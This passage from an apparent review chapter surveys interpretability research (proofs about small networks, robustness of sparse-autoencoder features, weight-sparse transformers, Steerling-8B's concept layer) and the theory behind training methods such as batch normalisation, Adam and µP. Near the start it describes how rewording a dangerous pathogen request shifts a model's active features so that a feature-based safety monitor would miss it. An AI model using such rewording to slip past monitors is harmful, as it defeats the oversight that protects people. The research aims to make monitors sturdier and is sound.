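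The same experiments also tested simpler accounts. A neuron's role is hard to describe because several features usually influence it at once. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10 percent of the loss it had recovered, while one trained to concentrate the influence on each neuron in one feature retained 63 percent. As with the proofs, simplifying the account had little effect on accuracy at first. The strongest feature's share of the influence on a neuron could rise from 30 to 60 percent with almost no increase in reconstruction error, but beyond that the error grew. Under a heavy penalty for interactions, the full reconstruction of the middle layer lost half of its original accuracy.

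Ladner and Althoff tested whether accounts of a network still hold when the input is reworded. In one of their examples, a dangerous request activates features related to growing a pathogen. Replacing one word with a synonym changes the strongest features to ones related to workplace culture, so a monitor that relied on them would let the request through.

Researchers compared the 20 strongest features in several language models before and after changes to a sentence's wording. With GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, replacing one word with a synonym left an average of about 11 of the 20 in place, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about five. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 18 and 14. Not all of this change comes from the autoencoder, because the language model may itself process the two sentences differently. A one-word change altered the model's next-token prediction in 21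 percent of cases.

To separate the two causes, Ladner and Althoff calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the difference between GPT-2 and its substitute for all inputs close to a given sentence. Both this limit and the largest differences they could find rose in later layers, so loose proofs don't fully explain the increase. When they retrained one autoencoder to reduce the limit, the limit fell by about 90 percent and the number of active features fell by 81 percent.

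Simplicity and worst-case accuracy thus improved together, which can happen if the original autoencoder was far from the best available compromise between them. But the proof guaranteed only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay the same. The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time, because the method can't yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model.

Robustness can differ even between parts with the same description. Researchers had labelled two attention heads in GPT-2 as detectors of repeated names. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests both heads on 60 sentences and calculates whether the finding is guaranteed to hold under small changes to the input's numerical representation. At one size of change, the guarantee held for one head in every sentence and for the other in only 1.7 percent of them. With changes four times as large,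 it failed for both.

### Whether worst-case proof is too strict

Many researchers would say they understand the largest-of-four networks well. The one-sentence account explains almost everything the networks do, and ablating the parts it leaves out hardly affects their accuracy. Yet proofs that make full use of the account guarantee an accuracy of 0.7 at best. The account looks poor when judged by these proofs, although its main claims are true. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, uses a looser standard, under which understanding a network means being able to predict its behaviour or achieve practical goals with it.

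Gross and colleagues reply that difficulties in proving something about a network are difficulties in understanding it. The modular addition networks support this view, because the loose bound there reveals that nobody has explained how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. A researcher who measured only the average error would have seen 3 to 5 percent and might not have noticed this gap.

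The reply is less convincing when there is nothing to explain. If it is only by chance that the noise in four matrices doesn't line up, a person who doesn't know why isn't missing part of the mechanism. Physicists can't prove, from the positions of the air molecules in a room, that the molecules won't all gather in one corner, but they don't take this to mean they misunderstand air. Worst-case proofs treat such coincidences the same way as real gaps in understanding, so a weak guarantee is only weak evidence against an account.

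A strong guarantee doesn't always show that people understand the network. The cubic proof reaches a bound of 0.953 without using the fact that attention grows with the size of a number, and brute force uses no facts about the mechanism. Even the shortest proofs take about two million operations, which no person could follow. Proof length measures how much checking an account saves a computer, not how easy the account is to read. The most informative result is a tight bound from a short proof that fails without the account, as in the work of Wu and colleagues.

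The accuracy an account needs also depends on who chooses the inputs. Average accuracy may be enough for a scientist who wants to know how a network usually finds the largest number. It isn't enough for a monitor that must recognise dangerous requests, because people trying to evade it will look for wording on which the account fails. For other purposes, Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst-case assumption and estimating what the unexplained parts would typically do.

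## What more understandable networks cost in capability

Researchers can change a network so that an accurate account of it is simpler, rather than simplify the account and risk making it less accurate. But the changed network may do its task less well or need more computation.

### Readable models for tables of data

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth for tabular data. In this data, each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a meaningful quantity, such as age or blood pressure. Rudin held that on many such problems a readable model predicts about as well as an opaque one, so people making serious decisions should use the readable one.

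Later comparisons partly support this. A popular kind of readable model, the generalised additive model, makes predictions with a sum of separate functions:

prediction = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

A reader can plot each function as a curve and see, for example, how the predicted risk of a disease rises with age. Kruschel and colleagues compared readable models, mainly of this kind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as strong evidence against the trade-off.

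Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. They compared these methods only with one another, so we can't tell from their results how well an opaque model would have done. On the 137 datasets that required predicting a number, the best methods were a flexible additive model and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Linear models, which are among the easiest to read, did worst. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no answers, most methods had similar scores. Billa and colleagues also report an "interpretability tax" in computation, because methods that search for very small models took much longer to train.

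Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and text. A table column labelled "age" already means something, but a single pixel means little, so a network has to build its own features over many layers. Researchers who want a readable language model therefore usually keep the deep network and restrict how its parts interact.

### Training with few connections

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream (the running list of numbers for each token, where each number is a channel). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which each neuron has only a few connections. This makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

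After each ordinary training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest networks. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. They also limited activations, but less severely, keeping the largest quarter at various points in the network.

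The networks learned to predict Python code. To find out how readable they were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each of which asks the network to choose between two possible next tokens. For example, the network has to:

- close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, whichever opened it
- end a row of a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list
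- follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set, or "+=" if it holds a string
- put a colon after "while True" but start a new line after "return True".

Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A node in the circuit is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a block reads from or writes to a single channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. They gave each node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. They held each switched-off node at its average activity over the training data. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent for the right token.

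On average across the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network with a similar training loss. In the reverse test, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit, and performance on the task fell severely.

### Closing strings and counting brackets

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Early in the network, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from it. The sign of that value determines which mark the network predicts. This description of the circuit leaves out no small weights, unlike the account of curve detectors in InceptionV1.

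The circuit that counts brackets also begins with a detector, which is active at every opening bracket. An attention head then averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far by attending to them equally. A second head compares this average with a threshold, and the network writes two closing brackets if the average is above it.

Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Suppose the detector's value is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a list inside another list has two opening brackets and an average of 0.2, while a simple list has one and an average of 0.1, so the network gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, which is below the threshold, and the network should make the mistake of closing only one bracket.

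The full network, with nothing ablated, did make this mistake on long lists. It also made the opposite mistake when the researchers put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. Dense networks of similar capability also failed on long lists. These confirmed predictions are strong evidence for the account.

However, Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits in this detail, and they chose ones that looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. They had to remove some redundant parts of the bracket circuit by hand and rescale others to compensate. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections in total, nine of them in the circuit, but the six channels of the bracket circuit have 283. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string,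 is only partly readable.

### The frontier between capability and interpretability

Gao and colleagues measure a network's capability by its loss on ordinary code, and its interpretability by the average number of edges in its circuits for the 20 tasks. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. The networks with the best available combinations of the two measures form a frontier, along which improving one worsens the other.

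Larger networks improve the trade-off between capability and understandability. When Gao and colleagues made a network wider but kept the same number of nonzero weights, both the loss and the size of the circuits fell. A wider network has more possible positions for its nonzero weights, and the choice of positions also stores information. With L nonzero weights among N, recording their positions takes roughly L × log₂N bits, so each doubling of N adds about one bit per nonzero weight. The same number of connections is also spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer.

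More training data, by contrast, lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. This is similar to the finding that Pythia models become less compressible as training goes on.

Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense networks of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units designed for such blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Training also has to compute updates for the zeroed weights, in case some of them become nonzero again, so making a network wider takes more computation even if the number of nonzero weights doesn't change.

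Some of this overhead could be avoided, since many neurons in the current networks never become active and the code could be faster. But Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips could not make sparse networks as efficient as dense ones, because wiring every weight separately takes up space. They have not managed to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A blog post about the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the overhead "a terrible cost" and treats having to train a new network as a drawback worth accepting for clean circuits.

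A sparse network is easier to understand, but it needs at least 100 times more computation than a dense network to reach the same loss. With the same computation, it would be much less capable.

### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit is useful only if the network relies on it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar networks on simple stories and tested them on three language tasks. On two tasks, the sparse networks had smaller circuits than a dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse networks had smaller circuits.

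Drori then checked whether the circuits matched the original networks. In a nonsense task, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No well-trained language model does this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. The search can therefore combine parts of a network into a circuit that performs a task the network itself doesn't perform.

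Some nodes also changed roles. One detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full network. In another case, an attention head that normally focuses on a person's name spread its attention evenly once the rest of the network was removed.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the sentences Drori used to find the circuit, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first person's gender or the one opposite to the second person's. The full network was right 81 percent of the time even when both people had the same gender, so it couldn't have relied on the second rule. But many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that was almost always wrong on these same-gender sentences.

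Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori also set ablated nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to the average. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that it had also made them less accurate. With averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits fail a stricter test, in which each supposedly irrelevant node takes on values from other inputs.

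The number of edges is therefore a poor measure of understanding when the search is also designed to reduce it. Gao and colleagues themselves call it a proxy. Their prediction about long lists is more convincing than the 16-fold difference in size because they tested the prediction on the whole network.

### Reading one weight at a time

Circuits describe a network only on chosen tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights have a simple role across all the text a network normally sees. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed most, and showed these passages to a language model, which wrote short Python functions to identify where the weight matters. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' network matters at the words "import" and "from".

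To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function applied, and then did the opposite. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it only where the function applies leaves an increase of 1 unit, the function recovers 90 percent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 8 units, those other places account for only 20 percent. The function's score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its function applied to no more than half of all positions and reliably scored at least 0.75 on new text. The results for samples of nonzero weights were:

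| Network | Connections | Interpretable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Python code | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, stories | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, general text | Dense | 0.4% |

The two networks trained on stories are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training made a weight about six times more likely to pass. In both sparse networks, roughly a quarter of the weights that mattered most passed, a higher rate than among the weights overall.

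But most nonzero weights still failed, and a function that identifies when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight computes. Most of the functions check only for particular tokens, so a weight that tracks whether the text is inside a string would probably fail even if its role were simple. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four networks stayed the same, so the advantage of sparse networks seems real.

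### Steerling-8B and its named concepts

Another approach sacrifices less capability by making only the last stage of the network readable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used this approach for Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs.

The first step was to make a list of concepts. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with words and phrases, such as "climate change adaptation". Software grouped the roughly 14 million different tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent clusters, and named and merged the rest. This produced 33,732 concepts, including topics, tones and types of writing. A smaller network then labelled the training text with these concepts.

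In an ordinary transformer, the last layer produces a list of numbers h, from which the network calculates a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits this list into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

Each concept has a learned direction, which the network multiplies by how active the concept is. The named part is the sum of these products for the 33,732 concepts. The unnamed part has the same form, but the network learns a much larger set of concepts for it without labels. Because the final calculation is linear, a token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from individual concepts and the remainder. A user can list the concepts that contributed most to a token's score, or add a concept's direction to the network's activations to make it produce more text about that concept.

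However, the sum would be exact for any set of concepts, even useless ones, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Madsen and colleagues recognise this, so they train the network to detect the labelled concepts, keep the remainder small, and prevent the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones. They also don't claim the whole network is understandable. The user learns which concepts affected a word but not how the earlier layers computed which concepts were relevant.

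### What Steerling-8B gives up

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more computation in training. This suggests that the concepts don't reduce capability much. But the other models also differ in data and training recipe, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts.

Madsen and colleagues therefore trained pairs of smaller networks, with and without the concept stage, over a 1,000-fold range of computation. They conclude that the concepts reduce capability by a small amount that stays the same at every scale. One reason to expect this is that the list of concepts doesn't get longer as the network grows, so the concept stage's share of the parameters falls from about 89 percent in a network with 10 million to 4 percent in Steerling-8B.

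The pairs show no sign of a growing penalty, but the fitted scaling laws are too uncertain to predict the penalty for much larger networks. For ordinary next-word predictors, the estimated irreducible loss was 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. These figures should be equal, because both kinds of network predict the same text. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the smallest networks with concepts did unusually badly, which makes improvement with size look too fast. For Steerling-8B, their best formula predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72.

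### What the concept measures show

Madsen and colleagues found that all four of their interpretability measures improved with more computation. In Steerling-8B, concepts account for 87.6 percent of the contributions to a token's score, measured by size regardless of sign. But this figure includes unnamed concepts. If a token got 1 point from named concepts, 7 from unnamed ones and 1.1 from the remainder, concepts would account for about 88 percent of the total, but named concepts would account for only 11 percent.

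Another measure is the network's error in detecting concepts in new text. This error is very low, but nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage, so a network could get a low error mostly by predicting that they are absent. A language model also rated how well the tokens that each concept promotes fit the concept's name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

Madsen and colleagues also tested the names on people. Annotators saw words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept, and in 55 percent of responses they rated the words as forming a recognisable idea. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the software's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for names of similar concepts. The names therefore describe the labelled text well, but this study doesn't test whether they describe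 what the network computes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that could also carry information about gender. Its calculated effect on a word would still be correct, but a reader would misunderstand the reason for that effect.

A more direct test would measure the concepts' explanation utility, meaning how much they help people predict Steerling-8B's behaviour on new inputs. Gao and colleagues' work on long lists is closer to such a test, though it covered only a few tasks and its readers were researchers. There is therefore better evidence of detailed understanding for sparse training, but much better evidence that Steerling-8B is capable enough to use.

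### Bridges to ordinary networks

Even a fully understood sparse network may work differently from the dense networks that people use. Gao and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the two work similarly. The tokens that are hard for a sparse network to predict are mostly hard for a dense one too, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense networks with different random initial weights. But the same tokens can be hard for two networks that process them differently. The shared failure on long lists is better evidence because it follows from a specific mechanism.

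Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two kinds of network directly. They trained a sparse network alongside an already trained dense one, with a bridge before each attention or perceptron block. Each bridge translates the dense network's activations into the sparse network's and back. Training rewards accurate translations, as well as hybrid runs that start in one network, cross a bridge, and finish in the other while still giving the dense network's predictions. So the sparse network has to match the dense one at every stage as well as in its final output.

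In the first experiment, which used two four-layer networks, the researchers entered a string that began with a double quotation mark and found the channel in the sparse network that represents the type of quotation mark. They changed this channel to the value it would have for a single quotation mark, and used the bridge to translate the change into the dense network's activations. The dense network became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second experiment, they edited a channel that distinguishes lines such as "while True" from lines such as "return True". The dense network became more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

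These edits show that what the researchers learned from the sparse network can help them control the dense one. The dense network may still calculate the type of mark by different steps, since a bridge could translate between two methods that reach the same intermediate result. Gao and colleagues ran only two experiments, with channels they picked by hand, and call the results preliminary.

A separate readable network may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the perceptron neurons in ordinary language models provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and used those neurons to trace circuits directly. If this works for many behaviours, researchers could avoid the computation needed for sparse training and wouldn't have to check whether a substitute network matches the original. Where it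 doesn't, Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridged sparse network for only a narrow range of important inputs, such as those that involve deception. This would take far less computation than building a readable copy of an entire frontier model.

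## Efficiency gains with and without an explanation

Sparse training makes a network easier to interpret but takes far more computation. Most engineers want the same result with less computation, and they often get it without knowing why their methods work. Simon and colleagues write that engineers still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error.

### Measures of efficiency and the pace of improvement

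Efficiency depends on which resource is scarce. In each training step, engineers usually estimate the gradient from a batch of examples. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate, so training takes fewer steps, but each step takes more computation. Simon and colleagues cite a simple model of this trade-off by McCandlish and colleagues, which has the form

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1.

S is the number of steps and E the number of examples processed to reach a given loss. S_min and E_min are the lowest values that any batch size could achieve, but no batch size minimizes both. A run that takes twice the minimum number of steps processes twice the minimum number of examples. Getting within 10 percent of the minimum number of steps requires 11 times the minimum number of examples.

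Money is the natural measure of efficiency for people who use trained models. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents.

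Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66 percent per quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. Part of the decline may therefore reflect competition rather than better technology. *how fast is algorithmic progress in ai inference* gives the same warning, and therefore tracks models with public weights. Anyone can run and sell these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them.

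*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold per year, based on prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It also explains why the price per token is a poor measure. A model with half the price per token costs five times as much per answer if it writes ten times as many tokens.

### Batch normalisation and its failed explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015, and it soon became a standard part of image classifiers because it made training faster and more stable. For each neuron, it takes the weighted sums x that the neuron computes for all the examples in a batch, and replaces each with

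(x − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean of these sums and σ is their standard deviation. If the sums for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, they become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then rescales and shifts the results by amounts it learns during training.

Ioffe and Szegedy expected batch normalisation to help because each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which are changing at the same time, so it has to keep adapting to new inputs. They called this problem internal covariate shift, and thought that batch normalisation reduced it by keeping the mean and variance of each layer's inputs stable.

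Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this by adding the instability back. They trained an image classifier without batch normalisation, with it, and with random noise added after each normalisation. The noise shifted and stretched the activations differently at every training step. The noisy network's layer inputs were less stable than those of the unnormalised network, but it trained much better than that network and almost as well as the one with normalisation alone. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalised network from training at all.

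Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shifts that learning causes directly, because random noise might differ from them. They calculated the gradient for a layer before and after updating the earlier layers. If those updates disrupt the layer's learning, the two gradients should differ. Batch normalisation often made the difference larger. In a 25-layer linear network, the two gradients were almost the same without batch normalisation and almost unrelated with it, yet the normalised network trained far better.

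Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation works by making the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. A gradient gives the slope only at the current weights, so if the slope changes abruptly, a large step may raise the loss. The researchers moved the weights along the gradient and measured how much the gradient changed. Early in training, this change was nearly a hundred times smaller with batch normalisation, which explains why engineers can use higher learning rates. Other ways of normalising activations also made the loss smoother and sped up training by a similar amount, even though they made the distribution of layer inputs less stable.

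Smoothness is a better explanation than covariate shift, but the evidence for smoothness is weaker than the evidence against covariate shift. The noise experiment changed stability while leaving normalisation in place, but no experiment in this study changed smoothness alone. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) instead attributes the benefit to separating the length of a neuron's weights from their direction. Doubling all the incoming weights of a normalised neuron doesn't change its output, so only their direction matters. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another explanation, for networks whose layers add to a running total. In these networks, batch normalisation makes most layers contribute little at first, so the network behaves like a shallower one. This behaviour could be what makes the loss smoother, so this explanation may be compatible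 with the smoothness one. Simon and colleagues still list normalisation among the features that a solvable model might help explain.

The false explanation led to the technique and did little harm to people who only wanted faster training. But it gave researchers no reason to try normalisation methods that leave the inputs unstable, some of which work just as well.

### Why Adam and Muon beat plain gradient descent

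Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every weight. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss is 50x² + 0.5y². The gradient is 100x in the x direction and y in the y direction. If the learning rate is above 0.02, x overshoots by more each time and training diverges. At a rate of 0.01, x reaches its best value, 0, in one step, but y covers only 1 percent of its remaining distance per step and takes about 230 steps to cover 90 percent of the total.

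Adam, a common optimiser (a learning rule that refines gradient descent), adjusts the step for each weight:

change in weight = −η × m / (√v + ε).

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If x and y both start at 1, their gradients are 100 and 1, but Adam's first step moves both by about η.

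Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, point out that this only works along the axes that correspond to single weights. If the loss is steep when x and y increase together and shallow when one rises as the other falls, both weights usually have large gradients, and rescaling each one doesn't separate the two directions. This is one reason for the interest in Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once. A matrix can stretch its input more in some directions than in others. Muon changes each proposed update to stretch its input roughly equally in every direction in which the update acts, which prevents a few directions from dominating.

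The ideal correction would use the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its slope changes in every direction, but calculating this requires too much computation for a large network. Adam uses the size of recent gradients instead, and it isn't obvious why this should be a good substitute. Lavie and colleagues cite recent work showing that methods like Adam approximate a method that uses curvature.

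Cohen and colleagues offered a different kind of explanation in 2025. According to Simon and colleagues, Cohen's group studied several optimisers that use the full dataset at every step, and found that the weights of realistic networks closely follow a smooth path that descends the loss while avoiding regions of high curvature. The optimiser's settings determine how strongly the path avoids these regions. On this view, an optimiser affects both how quickly training finishes and which network it produces. Researchers have not yet fully extended this result to training on small batches, which is how engineers use Adam and Muon in practice.

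These explanations could both be right, but an engineer who wants to know how much faster Muon would train a particular network still needs a trial run. Theory has been more useful for narrower questions. Theorists modelled training as a smooth path disturbed by random noise, and used this to work out how to adjust the learning rate when the batch size changes. If the batch becomes four times larger, plain gradient descent needs a learning rate about four times higher, whereas Adam needs one only about twice as high. An engineer can use this rule without knowing why Adam is better than plain gradient descent. Simon and colleagues also count Muon among the optimisers that theory motivated.

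### Why the best learning rate shifts with width

Engineers have to choose the learning rate and other settings, called hyperparameters, before training. Trying many values on a full-size large language model is too expensive, and copying the best values from a small network often fails. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that when the width of a simple image classifier (the number of neurons per layer) grew from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten. The best learning rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest network or made its training diverge.

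The paper explains the cause with a network that has one input, one output and n hidden neurons without nonlinear functions:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ) × x.

Under the usual scaling, each input weight u starts as a random number of typical size 1, and each output weight v as one of typical size 1/√n. Positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the sum is about 1 at any width. One step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 1 adds θu to each v and θv to each u, where θ depends on the error. The sum now also contains

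θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²) + θ(v₁² + … + vₙ²).

The terms in each group are squares, so they can't cancel. The first group adds up to about θn and the second to about θ, so in a network with 8,192 hidden neurons, a single step changes the output by thousands of times θ. Dividing the learning rate by n prevents this, but it also shrinks the second group to about θ/n. The second group is the effect of training the input weights, so in a wide network those weights would hardly learn.

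The solution, called maximal update parameterisation or µP, is to use different scales for different layers. In this example, the output weights start at a typical size of 1/n and their learning rate is divided by n, while the learning rate of the input weights is multiplied by n. Both groups then add up to about θ, whatever the width. With these corrections, the same value of the shared learning rate was best for image classifiers of width 128 and width 8,192.

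The rules for a transformer trained with Adam follow the same logic. A hidden neuron adds up inputs from n others, so its learning rate has to fall as n grows. The embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each token and doesn't sum across the width, so its learning rate can stay the same.

### What the method saved

*Tensor Programs V* applied these rules to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a version with 13 million parameters and copied the best one to the full model. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. The full model reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for an already well-tuned version. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, the researchers searched on a model 168 times smaller, using 7 percent as much compute as the main training run. The resulting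 model performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

The GPT-3 result exaggerates what the method achieved, because the comparison didn't isolate its effect. The researchers trained their model with more precise arithmetic to keep it from diverging. When they retrained the original model for comparison, they mistakenly gave it a different way of handling token positions. A smaller translation experiment is more convincing. With the same amount of computation, the researchers could try five combinations of settings on the full network or 64 on a network a quarter as wide. The median quality score was 35.00 when they searched on the full network and 35.33 when they used µP to transfer settings from the narrower one. Training diverged when they copied settings without µP.

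Many language model developers have since used variants of µP. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several models with published recipes and cites signs of similar methods in commercial models, such as configuration files for Grok-2.

### Limits of the method and its theory

A small network is useful for choosing a large network's learning rate only if its own best learning rate is already close to the large network's while its loss is still much higher. *Tensor Programs V* calls this a theoretical puzzle. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) stresses that the best learning rate must converge quickly compared with the loss, not just eventually. Suppose the loss approaches its limit in proportion to n^(−α) and the best learning rate approaches its limit in proportion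 to n^(−β). Near its minimum, the loss depends on the square of the error in the learning rate, so copying the rate from a network of width n adds about n^(−2β) to the large network's loss. Transfer works well if 2β is at least α. If α is 0.5 and β is 1, making the small network 100 times wider reduces its remaining excess loss to a tenth, but reduces the loss added by copying its learning rate to a ten-thousandth.

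The theory also assumes that the network is extremely wide compared with the number of training steps, and that each update to the weights aligns with the inputs to the layer. Kosson and colleagues measured this alignment in language models and found that it matched the theory only briefly at the start of training. After that, wider networks no longer needed smaller updates relative to their weights.

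What kept learning rates transferable was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Engineers commonly think of weight decay as a way to prevent overfitting. In Adam, however, it also controls the relative size of the updates, which eventually becomes proportional to

√(learning rate × weight decay).

If a network becomes four times wider, µP divides the learning rate of its hidden layers by four. Learning rates transferred well only when the researchers also multiplied the weight decay by four, which cancels the effect of µP later in training. They conclude that µP's smaller learning rate mainly makes the start of training gentler. A longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, could largely replace it.

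Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate µP from a standard scaling in which every layer's learning rate falls with width. Nearly all the benefit came from the higher learning rate for the embedding layer. Adding it to the standard scaling made transfer about as good as under µP, and removing it from µP made training unstable again. This is consistent with Kosson and colleagues' finding, because all 16 versions reduced the learning rate of the hidden layers. The result also supports part of the original theory, since *Tensor Programs V* warned that embeddings hardly learn in wide networks if their learning rate is too low.

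Other limits concern training length. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds that µP transfers the learning rate across widths but that longer runs need a lower one. Under the cube-root rule it uses, a run eight times longer needs half the learning rate. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) notes that even a small network takes too much compute to tune directly on trillions of tokens, so engineers must extrapolate from shorter runs. They must also choose the batch size separately, and published studies disagree about how it should grow.

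Theory therefore helped here, though partly for unexpected reasons. Like covariate shift, the theory of µP led engineers to a useful technique and then failed an important test. But it also made a numerical prediction about how each layer's learning rate should change with width, so later researchers could find out which parts were right.

### The bitter lesson

Computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a task. His main examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers wrote programs that used expert knowledge. This helped at first, but programs based on large-scale search or learning overtook them as computation became cheaper. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers kept resisting it.

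Later work on images fits this pattern. Convolutional networks such as InceptionV1 have locality and translational invariance built in, while transformers assume much less about images. Simon and colleagues report that the two perform similarly when they have the same computation, data and training recipe, so the built-in knowledge, though useful, was not essential.

The lesson is a generalisation from history and depends on the supply of computation and data. Lavie and colleagues discuss physics experiments in which data are scarce or a network has to fit on limited detector hardware, and building in known physical laws can still help there. The lesson also doesn't imply that progress comes only from bigger computers. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given benchmark score fell much faster than the price of computing power, so cheaper hardware can't explain the whole decline, even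 allowing for competition.

Much of the human knowledge that remains useful is about learning itself. For example, a rule for setting the learning rate in a wide network helps engineers use more computation, though it contains no facts about Go or grammar. Sutton's argument therefore gives system designers a reason to prefer methods that keep improving with scale, and to be wary of hand-written features that might limit what the system can learn. It is also a reason for caution about trying to make networks readable by deciding in advance which concepts they should use.

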